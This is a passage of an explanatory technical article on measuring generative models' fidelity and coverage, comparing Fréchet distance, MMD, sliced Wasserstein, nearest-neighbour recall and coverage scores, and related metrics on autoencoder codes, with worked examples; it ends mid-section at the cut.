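# Measuring how well generative models cover real data with a pretrained autoencoder's latent space

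## What is being measured, and how an autoencoder comes in

A generative model, or generator, learns from real examples, such as photographs or recordings of human movement, and produces new samples of the same kind. It has to learn the distribution of the data, meaning which sorts of example occur and how often. No single sample can show whether it has done so, because a generated face may be entirely convincing even if the model only ever produces one sort of face.

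*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two models with opposite faults. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that sorts real samples from generated ones, and both were trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first produced realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the second produced crude digits that appeared to include all ten. Their scores on the usual measure, a distance called FID for which lower is better, were 32 and 29 respectively, which gave little basis for choosing between them.

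The realistic model has better fidelity, which is how closely individual generated samples resemble real ones, whatever their variety. The crude one has better coverage, which means producing samples from every region where real data occur. Researchers call it mode dropping when a generator fails to produce whole kinds of real data (a mode is a region where the data are dense, such as the sevens). GANs are prone to it. Kilgour and Unterthiner (2019), in *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance*, mention GANs that learn to generate only one type of object, or only a few viewing angles. Many papers call coverage "diversity". Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, use the term for whether the generated samples cover the full variability of the real ones. The term can be misleading, because a generator can produce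 widely varied samples that resemble no real data.

Coverage in this sense is a fairly weak requirement. A generator that produces a seven once in 10,000 tries covers the sevens, although a test on 1,000 samples will miss them about nine times out of ten. Coverage also doesn't require originality. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a lookup table of stored training images yields convincing samples, and a large enough table would also cover the training data.

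Sajjadi and colleagues simulated mode dropping with real images. They took their reference set (the real samples that serve as the standard of comparison) from five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In place of a generator's output they used other real images, first from one class, then from two, and so on up to all ten. FID rose both when classes were missing and when there were extra ones. A set with four classes therefore scored about the same as a set with six, though one lacked a class from the reference set and the other had a class that wasn't in it. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this ambiguity to symmetry. Swapping the real and generated sets doesn't change such a score, so it can show the size of a discrepancy but not its direction.

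A perfect distance of this sort would still be useful when its value is low, since a value of zero would rule out both faults. But it is hard to find a distance good enough that a low value rules them out.

### Why not compare the data directly?

One could instead compute the probability that the model assigns to held-out real data, without drawing samples. A model that has dropped a mode would do badly, because it assigns almost no probability to real examples of that kind. But there is no practical way to compute this probability for GANs, and Theis and colleagues show that it is nearly useless for measuring fidelity even when it can be computed. Suppose a model draws from an excellent generator 1% of the time and emits white noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it assigns) is lower than the excellent generator's by at most log 100, about 4.61, while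 the differences between models can run into the thousands for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

With only samples to compare, we need a way to measure the distance between two of them. For images, the obvious choice is the Euclidean distance between vectors of their pixel values. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels gives a vector of almost 50,000 numbers.

If a picture consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The two pictures' vectors are then as far apart as possible, though hardly anybody could see the difference. A blank grey rectangle is only half as far from the original.

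The same thing happens with photographs, though less extremely. Theis and colleagues cropped the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to 28 by 28 pixels, then shifted the cropping window diagonally by one to four pixels. For each shifted crop, they found the nearest original crop. In one example, a two-pixel shift barely changed how the image looked but made a different picture its nearest neighbour. They add that such switches become more likely as the dataset grows.

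This is a serious flaw in a measure of coverage, because a generator of sharp, varied images will rarely place every edge on the same pixel as some real photograph. It would therefore appear to leave most of the real data uncovered, while a generator of grey blurs would produce images at a moderate distance from all of the real data. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) reports a failure of this kind in practice. It compared real images with mixtures of real and generated ones. A usable measure should rise as the share of generated images grows, but in pixel space two of the measures did not.

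The same study treats choosing a distance as choosing a representation. We can apply a function φ to both samples and measure ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ instead of ‖x − x′‖. If φ maps the shifted stripes and the original stripes to nearly the same vector, this solves the problem. In practice φ is a trained neural network, and the space of its output vectors is called a feature space.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is one way to get such a function without any labels on the data. It is a network that learns to compress an input into a short vector and to rebuild the input from that vector. The encoder, E, is the half that turns a sample x into its latent code E(x); the decoder, D, turns the code back into data. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction loss small. For M training samples its most common form is

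L = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

that is, the average squared difference between each sample and its rebuilt version. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, notes that a network with enough room can bring this loss to zero by simply passing its input through unchanged, which would be no use to anyone. The standard remedy is a bottleneck: the code has far fewer numbers than the input, so the network cannot copy and has to exploit regularities in the data.

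Michelucci's example uses MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels. With a code of only 8 numbers, the autoencoder rebuilds a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. With 16, the rebuilt digits are imperfect but almost always legible, and with 64 they look much better.

Pixel distance is a bad way to compare samples, so it is somewhat circular to replace it with codes from an autoencoder whose reconstruction loss is a pixel distance. A 4 and a 9 share most of their ink, so confusing them adds little to the loss. The argument for using the codes anyway relies on the bottleneck. *BIPS* (2021), a paper on generating indoor panoramas, argues that latent features contain high-level information because the network has to reconstruct the whole input from them. That is plausible, but the loss doesn't require the codes to keep what a person would consider important.

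Several variants change what the codes look like or what the network has to rebuild:

- A **variational** autoencoder, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced, maps each input to a small Gaussian cloud of codes instead of a point. An extra penalty during training pulls these clouds towards one fixed Gaussian distribution. A plain autoencoder, as Kächele, Coblenz and Grothe (2025), in *A comparison of latent space modeling techniques in a plain-vanilla autoencoder setting*, stress, leaves its codes free to take whatever shape training produces.
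- A **vector-quantised** autoencoder, from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), keeps a learned codebook of vectors and replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry. For an image, the code is a grid of such entries.
- A **denoising** autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to rebuild the clean original. This rewards the encoder for giving noisy and clean versions of a sample similar codes, which can be a drawback if noise is the very fault one hopes to measure.
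- A **masked** autoencoder is a relative of the denoising kind. In the version of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, training hides about 75% of an image's patches, and the network fills in the missing pixels from the rest.

### The procedure

With an autoencoder available, evaluating a generator goes as follows.

1. Train the autoencoder on real data. No generated sample enters at this stage.
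2. Freeze the encoder, meaning that its weights no longer change, and set the decoder aside.
3. Encode the reference set and a batch of generated samples. With 10,000 of each and a code of 16 numbers, this gives two clouds of 10,000 points in a 16-dimensional space.
4. Compute a statistic on the two clouds. It may be a Fréchet distance, which compares only their means and covariances, or a count of real points that have generated points nearby, as in recall and the "coverage score" (one particular formula, as opposed to coverage itself).
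5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each generator, with the same encoder, reference set and number of samples, and compare the results.

The last step matters because the distance has no natural scale. The same generator may have a distance of 5 in one autoencoder's latent space and 50 in another's.

This recipe began with classifiers. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which replaces pixels with "vision-relevant features" from Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the statistic to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Because FID works only for images, the text experiments in the 2017 paper relied on counts of short runs of characters instead. Versions for video and audio followed within two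 years, each using a network already trained on that kind of data.

Other fields had no such network. *Speech Gesture Generation from the Trimodal Context* (2020) reports that no general feature extractor existed for gestures, so it trained an autoencoder on motion-capture recordings and used its encoder to extract features. *BIPS* also trained an autoencoder, for panoramas, and *Fréchet Denoised Distance* (2024) used a denoising autoencoder for engineering designs. Simulated plasma turbulence has no classifier either, and *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) instead takes its features from a network trained to predict how the plasma evolves.

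### Two parts, either of which can fail

Every metric built this way has an encoder and a statistic, and one can replace either without changing the other. *Exponential capacity scaling of classical GANs* (2026) keeps the autoencoder, which compresses small colour images into 24 numbers, but computes a Jensen–Shannon divergence on the codes where others would use a Fréchet distance.

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) instead keep the statistic fixed and test how changing the encoder affects scores for video. They add artificial distortions to real videos, some identical in every frame and others varying from frame to frame, which produces flicker. The Fréchet distance barely responds to the flicker when the features come from an action-recognition network, but it responds much more when they come from a network trained on unlabelled video. Since the formula is the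 same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the encoder.

An encoder fails when it gives the same code to samples that differ in a way that matters, and no statistic can then recover the difference. The gesture researchers found this when they added sudden, plainly unnatural jerks to recorded movements and their distance stayed low. The autoencoder's reconstructions showed that it tended to smooth the jerks away. The statistic can also fail, if the two sets of codes differ but it computes nearly the same summary for both. Both failures produce a small distance, so the distance alone can't distinguish them.

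Large distances are easier to interpret than small ones. A frozen encoder gives identical inputs identical codes, so if the real and generated codes differ by more than chance variation in sampling can explain, the generated data differ from the real data in some respect. But matching codes don't guarantee matching data, so they aren't enough to show that the model covers the real data.

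## Comparing two sets of codes by their overall shape

Suppose for now that the encoder keeps every difference that matters, so that only the statistic can go wrong. The usual statistic is the Fréchet distance, which reduces each set of codes to a mean and a covariance matrix. For codes of d numbers, the mean μ is the average code. The covariance Σ is a d-by-d table with the variance of each number on its diagonal, while the other entries record how each pair of numbers varies together. If μ₁ and Σ₁ describe the real codes and μ₂ and Σ₂ the generated ones, then

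FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two average codes. In the second, the trace, Tr, sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, so Tr(Σ₁) is the total variance of the real codes. The power ½ means a matrix square root, the matrix that gives Σ₁ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, the subtracted part is 2Σ₁ and the second term is zero. Otherwise the second term is positive, whether the two clouds of codes differ in size or only in orientation.

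The formula comes from a transport problem. If two distributions are piles of sand, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average squared distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other. This is hard to compute in general, but for two Gaussians it equals the expression above. The Fréchet distance is therefore this quantity for Gaussians fitted to the two sets of codes. It is in squared units of the codes, so an axis with larger numbers counts for more, even though an autoencoder can rescale its axes without changing what it reconstructs.

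When the code is a single number, with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula shrinks to

FD = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If the real codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated codes have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance between them is therefore 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

### A distance of zero with every mode missed

Let the real codes be −2, 0 and 2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and let the generated codes be −1 and 1, with probability 1/2 each. Both means are 0. The real variance is 4/8 + 4/8 = 1 (the zeros add nothing), and the generated variance is also 1. The Fréchet distance is therefore 0, even though the generator never produces any of the three real codes. Training the generator to minimise this distance would not correct the mismatch, because the distance is already at its minimum.

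Jajeśniak, Kościelniak and colleagues ran a test of this kind in two dimensions in *Interpoint Inception Distance* (2024). They compared a standard Gaussian, which forms a single round cloud, with a distribution in which each coordinate was an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −m and m. They narrowed these two Gaussians as m grew to keep each coordinate's total variance at 1, so at m = 0.95 the second distribution formed four separate, tight clusters. With 10,000 samples, the Fréchet distance showed no difference between the two distributions at any value of m.

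The features of Inception-v3 are not Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) note in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. An autoencoder's codes may be closer to Gaussian. In *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels*, Spence, Liaudat and colleagues (2026) computed a Fréchet distance on 12-number codes of MNIST digits from a variational autoencoder. They argue that the distance is informative because training pushes the codes of the real data towards a Gaussian.

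That argument applies only to the real data, since nothing pushes the codes of generated samples towards a Gaussian. In the test by Jajeśniak and colleagues, the first distribution was exactly Gaussian, but the comparison still did not detect the four clusters. A variational autoencoder makes the fitted Gaussian a better description of the real data, but many wrong distributions of generated codes can have the same mean and covariance as that Gaussian.

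When the means and covariances are exact, the Fréchet distance between two distributions of codes is at most their squared 2-Wasserstein distance, so it can underestimate how much they differ but never overestimate it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

One alternative compares individual codes instead of summaries. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that gives the similarity of two codes. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

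MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

where each average runs over independently drawn pairs. If generated codes fall in the same places as real ones, and equally often, a mixed pair is as similar on average as a pair from one set, and the result is 0.

In the example, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.6445 within the real codes, 0.5677 within the generated codes and 0.5321 between the two. MMD² is therefore 0.1480, whereas the Fréchet distance was 0. The Gaussian kernel is what Bińkowski and colleagues call characteristic, which means that MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

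That guarantee assumes unlimited samples. With a finite sample, the result depends heavily on the bandwidth σ. With σ = 10, every pair of codes in the example looks nearly identical, and MMD² falls to about 0.00000002, far below the sampling noise for 10,000 codes. If σ is very small, almost every pair gets a similarity near 0, because codes from a real encoder seldom coincide, and the estimate depends on the few pairs that happen to be close. This problem gets worse as codes get longer. For this reason, Bińkowski and colleagues preferred the rational quadratic kernel, (1 + ‖x − y‖²/2α)^(−α), when they trained GANs. It falls off more slowly with distance and is still characteristic.

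For evaluation, they chose the cubic kernel (x·y/d + 1)³ because it has no bandwidth to tune. MMD with this kernel on Inception features is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). The expanded cube contains only products of up to three coordinates, so KID compares only means, variances and skewness. Both distributions in the example are symmetric, so their skewness is 0, and the cubic kernel gives a distance of 0, as the Fréchet distance does. Jajeśniak and colleagues note that, in general, neither FID nor KID can separate distributions that share their first three moments.

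Their own proposal, which uses neither the kernel nor the Gaussian, collects the distances between pairs of real codes, between pairs of generated codes, and between mixed pairs, then compares the three lists as one-dimensional distributions. They cite a theorem showing that these distance distributions match only if the two original distributions do. In the example, two real codes are 0, 2 or 4 apart and two generated codes are 0 or 2 apart, but a real and a generated code are always 1 or 3 apart, so no mixed distance occurs within either set. The method's sensitivity varies, however. On the two-dimensional mixtures, one version began to detect a difference only at m ≈ 0.6.

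MMD compares all pairs of codes, so its computing time grows as n²d for n codes of d numbers, while that of the Fréchet distance grows as nd² + d³. For 10,000 codes of 16 numbers, MMD takes roughly 1.6 billion operations and the Fréchet distance roughly 2.6 million. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing MMD on small subsets and averaging the results.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

We could also solve the transport problem directly on the codes, without fitting Gaussians. With long codes, this means finding the best way to pair thousands of points, and the result needs a great many samples to become stable. In one dimension, we can easily find the best pairing by sorting both sets and matching their values in order, from smallest to largest.

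In the example, this plan moves the real codes at −2 up to −1 and those at 2 down to 1, and splits the codes at 0 evenly between −1 and 1. Every code moves by 1, so the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1, which equals the standard deviation of the data.

The sliced Wasserstein distance extends this to longer codes. To compute it, one projects both sets onto a random line, solves the one-dimensional problem by sorting, and averages the results over many lines. It needs no bandwidth, but one has to choose the number of lines, and long codes dilute the result. If the two sets differ only by a shift along one of d axes, a random line captures on average 1/d of the squared shift, which is 1/16 for a 16-number code and 1/2,048 for Inception features. Projecting a long code onto a random line also mixes many coordinates, which tends to blur separate clusters into a single hump.

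Because samples are finite, the distance is above 0 even between two sets drawn from the same distribution. Spence and colleagues used the distance to judge networks that restore blurred digits, comparing images together with their blurred versions over 1,000 directions and 5,000 samples per set. Two separate sets of real pairs were (5.57 ± 0.51) × 10⁻⁵ apart. In the same units, their networks with 32 and 64 steps scored 6.72 and 6.95. This difference is less than half of the variation in the real-against-real figure, so it is no reason to prefer the 32-step network. Most of the other measures in the study favoured the 64-step network.

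### One number for two faults

All of these distances mix fidelity with coverage, as FID did for the two MNIST generators, and the one-dimensional Fréchet formula shows why. Suppose half of the real codes are −1 and half are 1, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. One generator has dropped a mode and always produces 1. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0, so its distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Another generator produces both modes equally often but adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 to each code. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 2.4, so its distance is also about 2. A generator with perfect fidelity that misses half the data therefore scores about the same as one with full coverage and poor fidelity. Looking at the two terms separately doesn't isolate the faults either, because dropping the mode changed both the mean and the standard deviation.

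In October 2026 Lee and Kim published a way to take the number apart. The cheapest plan for moving one fitted Gaussian onto the other sends each real point x to a definite place T(x), and the Fréchet distance is the average of ‖x − T(x)‖². For any direction w of length 1, they define

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

which counts only the movement along w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the values for d perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Lee and Kim choose the directions so that the first carries as large a share as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. They then look for concepts that describe the leading directions, and check whether the two sets differ along each one in their mean or in their spread.

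For images, the study compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with 30,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. The FID was 14.6. Of the 2,048 directions in Inception's feature space, the first accounted for 24.0% of the distance, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%. The study labelled these directions using a list of 24 photographic concepts and CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The first direction ran mainly from cluttered scenes to simple compositions, and the generated images were shifted towards the simple end. The second was a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. Along it, the two sets had the same mean, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. The FID combines this loss of variety and the shift towards simple compositions into a single number.

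This helps explain a known puzzle about Stable Diffusion, which turns noise into an image in a series of steps. Taking more steps improves the images' scores from ImageReward, a model that rates single images, but worsens FID on COCO. When Lee and Kim went from 15 steps to 50, two thirds of the rise in FID lay along the first direction, as the images drifted further towards simple compositions. The extra steps lowered FID against two collections of face photographs, so whether the same change in the generator appears to be an improvement can depend on the reference set.

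The decomposition shows why the choice of encoder mattered so much for the flickering videos. With motion blur as the distortion, the leading direction for appearance accounted for 33% of the distance in the action-recognition network's features, and the leading direction for flicker accounted for 2%. In the features of the network trained on unlabelled video, they accounted for 6% and 47%, respectively.

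The protein result is the most relevant to coverage. Lee and Kim generated 467 protein structures with a model called La-Proteina and compared them with 4,943 known ones. Real proteins contain both coiled segments (alpha helices) and flat ones (beta sheets), but 58% of the generated structures had no beta sheet. Yet the direction from helices to sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while a single direction for the regularity of the structure accounted for 66%. The next direction, related to the uniformity of the backbone, accounted for 14%, and the generated proteins had only 0.05 times the real variance along it. The easiest way for a developer to improve this score would be to make the structures less regular, which might not add the missing beta sheets.

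The names of the directions are less reliable than their shares of the distance. In the image study, the concept of simple composition alone accounted for 10.9% of the distance, less than half the share of the direction named after it. The method also starts from the two fitted Gaussians, so it can't detect differences that they don't capture. In the example with codes at −2, 0 and 2, the two Gaussians are identical, so the optimal transport plan moves nothing and the method assigns 0 to every direction.

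### How many samples the distance needs

In practice, the means and covariances are estimated from samples, and the resulting error in the Fréchet distance does not average out. Suppose a generator is perfect, so the true distance is 0. Its sample mean will still differ a little from that of the real data, and the formula squares the difference. The estimate can therefore be above 0 but never below it, which makes it too high on average. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should be about 0 apart. With 10,000 samples, the FID was about 8.1 and still falling as they added more. KID, which has an unbiased estimator, was already close to 0 with 2,000. Repeated FID estimates also agreed closely with one another, so someone could easily think the value was right.

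Most of the error comes from the covariance, which has 2,098,176 separate entries to estimate for 2,048 features. With 2,048 samples or fewer, the sample covariance must have zero variance in at least one direction, because n points span at most n − 1 directions around their mean. The generated set then appears not to vary in a direction where it may vary as much as the real data. A few more samples remove the exact zeros but leave many of the variances badly wrong.

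Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian codes of bounded scale the worst-case bias grows as d²/n, where d is the length of the code and n is the number of samples. Doubling the code's length therefore requires four times as many samples to keep the worst-case bias the same. In the simplest case, where the real statistics are known exactly, the generator is perfect and every direction has variance 1, their expansion gives a bias of about d/n + d(d + 1)/4n. With 10,000 samples, this is 0.0084 for a 16-number code and about 105 for a 2,048-number code. As a share of total variance, which also grows with code length, the bias is 0.05% for the shorter code and 5% for the longer one.

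Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias differs between generators, so it can change their ranking. They write the expected score from N samples as the true value plus K/N, where K depends on the generator. When they independently trained two GANs of the same design, which one had the better FID depended on the number of samples. Using the same N for both, as most papers do, doesn't solve this. Bińkowski and colleagues had already constructed a case with 2,048 dimensions in which FID estimates from even 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order.

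In the simplest case, the bias even favours less varied generators, which is a problem when measuring coverage. This happens because the error in a sample covariance grows with the spread of the samples. With 2,048 directions and 10,000 samples again, the perfect generator scores about 105. A generator whose standard deviation is 2% too small in every direction has a true distance of 0.8, but its bias is only about 103, so it gets a better score of about 104. The effect is smaller for real features, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions.

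The standard correction uses the K/N pattern in the bias. Chong and Forsyth compute FID at 15 sample sizes, plot the results against 1/N, and extend the straight line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to unlimited samples. They call the result FID∞. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler version that splits the samples into one third and two thirds, doubles the score of the larger part, and subtracts the score of the smaller. The larger part has a bias of 3K/(2N), which doubles to 3K/N. This equals the bias of the smaller part, so the two cancel.

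What remains after this correction can still grow as d³/n². Chen and colleagues therefore propose two further methods. VALE also cancels higher powers of 1/N, and gives more weight to the less noisy estimates. RTD uses some of the samples for a first rough covariance and estimates the remaining corrections from separate batches. They tested all of these on seven image generators, with reference values from 300,000 samples each. The average errors on Inception features were:

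| Method | 10,000 samples | 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected FID | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE (second order) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.59 | 0.08 |

RTD has the best theoretical guarantee and was the most accurate at 50,000 samples, but it is useless at 10,000. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) corrects the bias more directly, by estimating its leading term from the samples and subtracting it. This requires more samples than dimensions.

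A small autoencoder code makes much of this machinery unnecessary. The covariance of a 16-number code has 136 separate entries, and the worst-case bias is 16,384 (128²) times smaller than for 2,048 features. Researchers with little data may have no choice but to use few dimensions. The protein comparison starts from 1,536 features, but 467 structures are too few for a full-rank covariance of that size, so the metric first projects the features onto 32 directions. Lee and Kim point out that this projection can never increase the distance. It makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then misses any difference that lies only in the discarded directions.

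## Counting which real samples are covered

A single distance can't show which part of the real data a generator has missed. A more direct approach is to check whether each real code has a generated code nearby, and report the share that do. "Nearby" is hard to define because a fixed radius won't work when codes are crowded in one place and sparse in another.

The usual answer is to let each code set its own radius. We choose a small number k, measure the distance from a code to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and call everything within that distance its neighbourhood. Let x₁, …, x_N be the real codes, y₁, …, y_M the generated ones, and r the radius of a code's neighbourhood. If 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the two main scores are

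recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ r(yⱼ) for at least one j]

coverage score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ r(xᵢ) for at least one j]

Recall and coverage differ only in whether the neighbourhoods are centred on generated or real codes. Recall, in the form Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave it in 2019, counts the real codes that fall inside the neighbourhood of at least one generated code. Coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020, counts the real codes whose own neighbourhoods contain at least one generated code.

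Suppose the real codes are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, the generated codes are 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.1, and k is 1. The generator has missed the group at 10 and 11. For recall, the generated code at 0.2 has its nearest generated neighbour at 0.9, so its neighbourhood runs from −0.5 to 0.9 and contains the real code 0. The other neighbourhoods contain the real codes 1 and 2, but none contains 10 or 11, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6. For the coverage score, each real code's neighbourhood has radius 1, the distance to its nearest real neighbour. The neighbourhoods of 0, 1 and 2 contain generated codes, while those of 10 and 11 contain none, so this score is also 0.6.

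Suppose the generator produces one more sample, a meaningless one with the code 30. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 2.1, so its neighbourhood has a radius of 27.9 and includes 10 and 11. Recall rises to 1.0, although the generator still produces nothing like the missing group. The coverage score stays at 0.6 because 30 is not in any real sample's neighbourhood.

The coverage score has the opposite weakness. If we remove the real code 11 (and the outlier), the nearest real neighbour of the code at 10 is 2. Its neighbourhood then runs from 2 to 18, which includes the generated code 2.1, so the coverage score is a perfect 1.0. Recall is 0.75, which is correct. In general, when a kind of real data has k or fewer samples in the reference set, their neighbourhoods must reach into some other kind, and the score may then count them as covered. The score is therefore most likely to be wrong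 about rare modes.

### Identical distributions, outliers and dropped modes

Naeem and colleagues first tested what a perfect generator would score. They drew the real and generated samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian and got a recall of 0.67 and a coverage score of 0.97. A perfect generator's recall has no simple formula and changes with the data, so it is hard to know whether 0.67 is bad.

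The expected coverage score of a perfect generator can be calculated with a formula. A real code's neighbourhood contains no generated code if its k nearest codes, out of all the other real and generated ones, are all real. If the two distributions are identical and the sets are the same size, each of those k codes is real with a probability of about 1/2, so the expected score is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.969 for k = 5, whatever the data or the length of the code. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 samples in each set. With five codes in each set and k = 1, a perfect generator scores only 0.56 on average by the exact formula, so the 0.6 in the example would not by itself show that anything was missing.

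They then added a single outlier to the generated samples and shifted the generated Gaussian away from the real one, in the direction opposite the outlier. Recall began to rise again as the Gaussian moved away, because the outlier's neighbourhood grew until it included the real codes. The coverage score hardly changed. They also tested images from StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces and bedrooms, by setting aside its most isolated outputs, about one in eleven. These outputs were visibly more distorted than the rest, but putting them back raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. The coverage score rose by less than 2%.

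The test for mode dropping used real data with ten clusters. When the generated data lost whole clusters one by one, recall and coverage both fell. But when nine clusters shrank simultaneously, coverage fell gradually, while recall did not fall until the remaining cluster held 90% of the samples. The same happened with MNIST digits as the share of zeros grew.

The coverage score also detected a loss of variety that likelihood did not. Naeem and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to generate digits, then restricted the latent codes it could generate them from. Its negative log-likelihood improved slightly, from 41.4 to 40.2, but its coverage score dropped from 0.411 to 0.291.

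### Spread without a reference set

Recall rose in the worked example because one stray code widened the generated set. Some popular measures of diversity depend only on this spread. One is the average pairwise distance, which is the mean distance between two codes from the same set. It is 6.2 for the five real codes and 0.94 for the five generated ones. Adding the stray code at 30 raises the generated set's average to 10.22, so one bad sample makes the generator appear more varied than the real data.

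*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) uses the average pairwise distance to evaluate simulated drivers and simulated people handing over objects. It subtracts the value for real human behaviour from the model's value. This is better than using the model's value alone, but a gap of zero still doesn't establish coverage. If the stray code were at 17.94, the gap would be zero, but the generator would still have missed 10 and 11.

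The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrows a measure of biodiversity from ecology. To compute it for n codes, one fills an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, where each code has a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of distinct samples. It is 1 if all the codes are identical and n if no two are at all similar. It is 10 if the codes form ten equally common clusters, identical within each cluster and completely dissimilar between clusters. It is 1.38 if there are two such clusters, holding 90% and 10% of the codes. The amount of computation can be a problem. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives it as n²d + n³ operations, or about a trillion for 10,000 codes. *seqme*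 (2025), a software library for evaluating designed biological sequences, includes a faster approximation.

The same library describes the Vendi score as "reference-free", which is convenient when there are no real data to compare with, but it also means the score cannot measure coverage. A generator that produces seven of the ten digits and three kinds of scribble, all equally often, could score 10, the same as one that produces every digit. The score depends entirely on the similarities between samples, so changing the encoder can change it. If the generated set scores much lower than an equally large real set, that is a reason to suspect that the generator misses some of the real data. A matching or higher score doesn't show whether the samples vary in the same ways as the real data.

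### Neighbourhoods that are too large

Two critiques from November 2026 again use the real data as the reference but find that recall and the coverage score are too high. Vashist and colleagues begin with a real set of five points in a plane, the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated set is the centre itself plus the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned so that its corners fall between the real ones. The sets share no points, but with k = 1, recall and the coverage score are both 1. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the means and covariances match.

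In this example, a generator that only ever produced the centre point would also get a perfect coverage score of 1. The real corners are 1.18 apart, so each has a neighbourhood of that radius, and all five neighbourhoods contain the centre.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) found something similar in real images in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. They compared the output of RESFLOW, an older image generator, with 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With k = 5, the neighbourhoods of 1,627 photographs contained at least one generated image, and four of those neighbourhoods contained more than 10,000 each. The four belonged to unusual photographs, such as an almost entirely grey picture of a ship. When they capped every radius at the median, only 19 neighbourhoods still contained a generated image. Nearly all of the original coverage score of about 3%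 therefore came from oversized neighbourhoods.

A larger k makes neighbourhoods larger still. Vashist and colleagues used Inception features to compare 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a generator that makes an image in a single step. The table shows their results beside the coverage score expected of a perfect generator, calculated with Naeem and colleagues' formula.

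| k | Recall | Coverage score | Expected coverage score of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vashist and colleagues present this as evidence that the scores depend too much on k, which they do. The last column also shows that the coverage score can't distinguish this generator from real photographs at any of these values of k, so choosing k more carefully wouldn't help.

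Their alternative drops neighbourhoods altogether. Chamfer distance, which researchers already used to compare 3D shapes, averages the distance from each point in one set to the nearest point in the other. It has two directions:

Chamfer-Coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

Chamfer-Fidelity = (1/M) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

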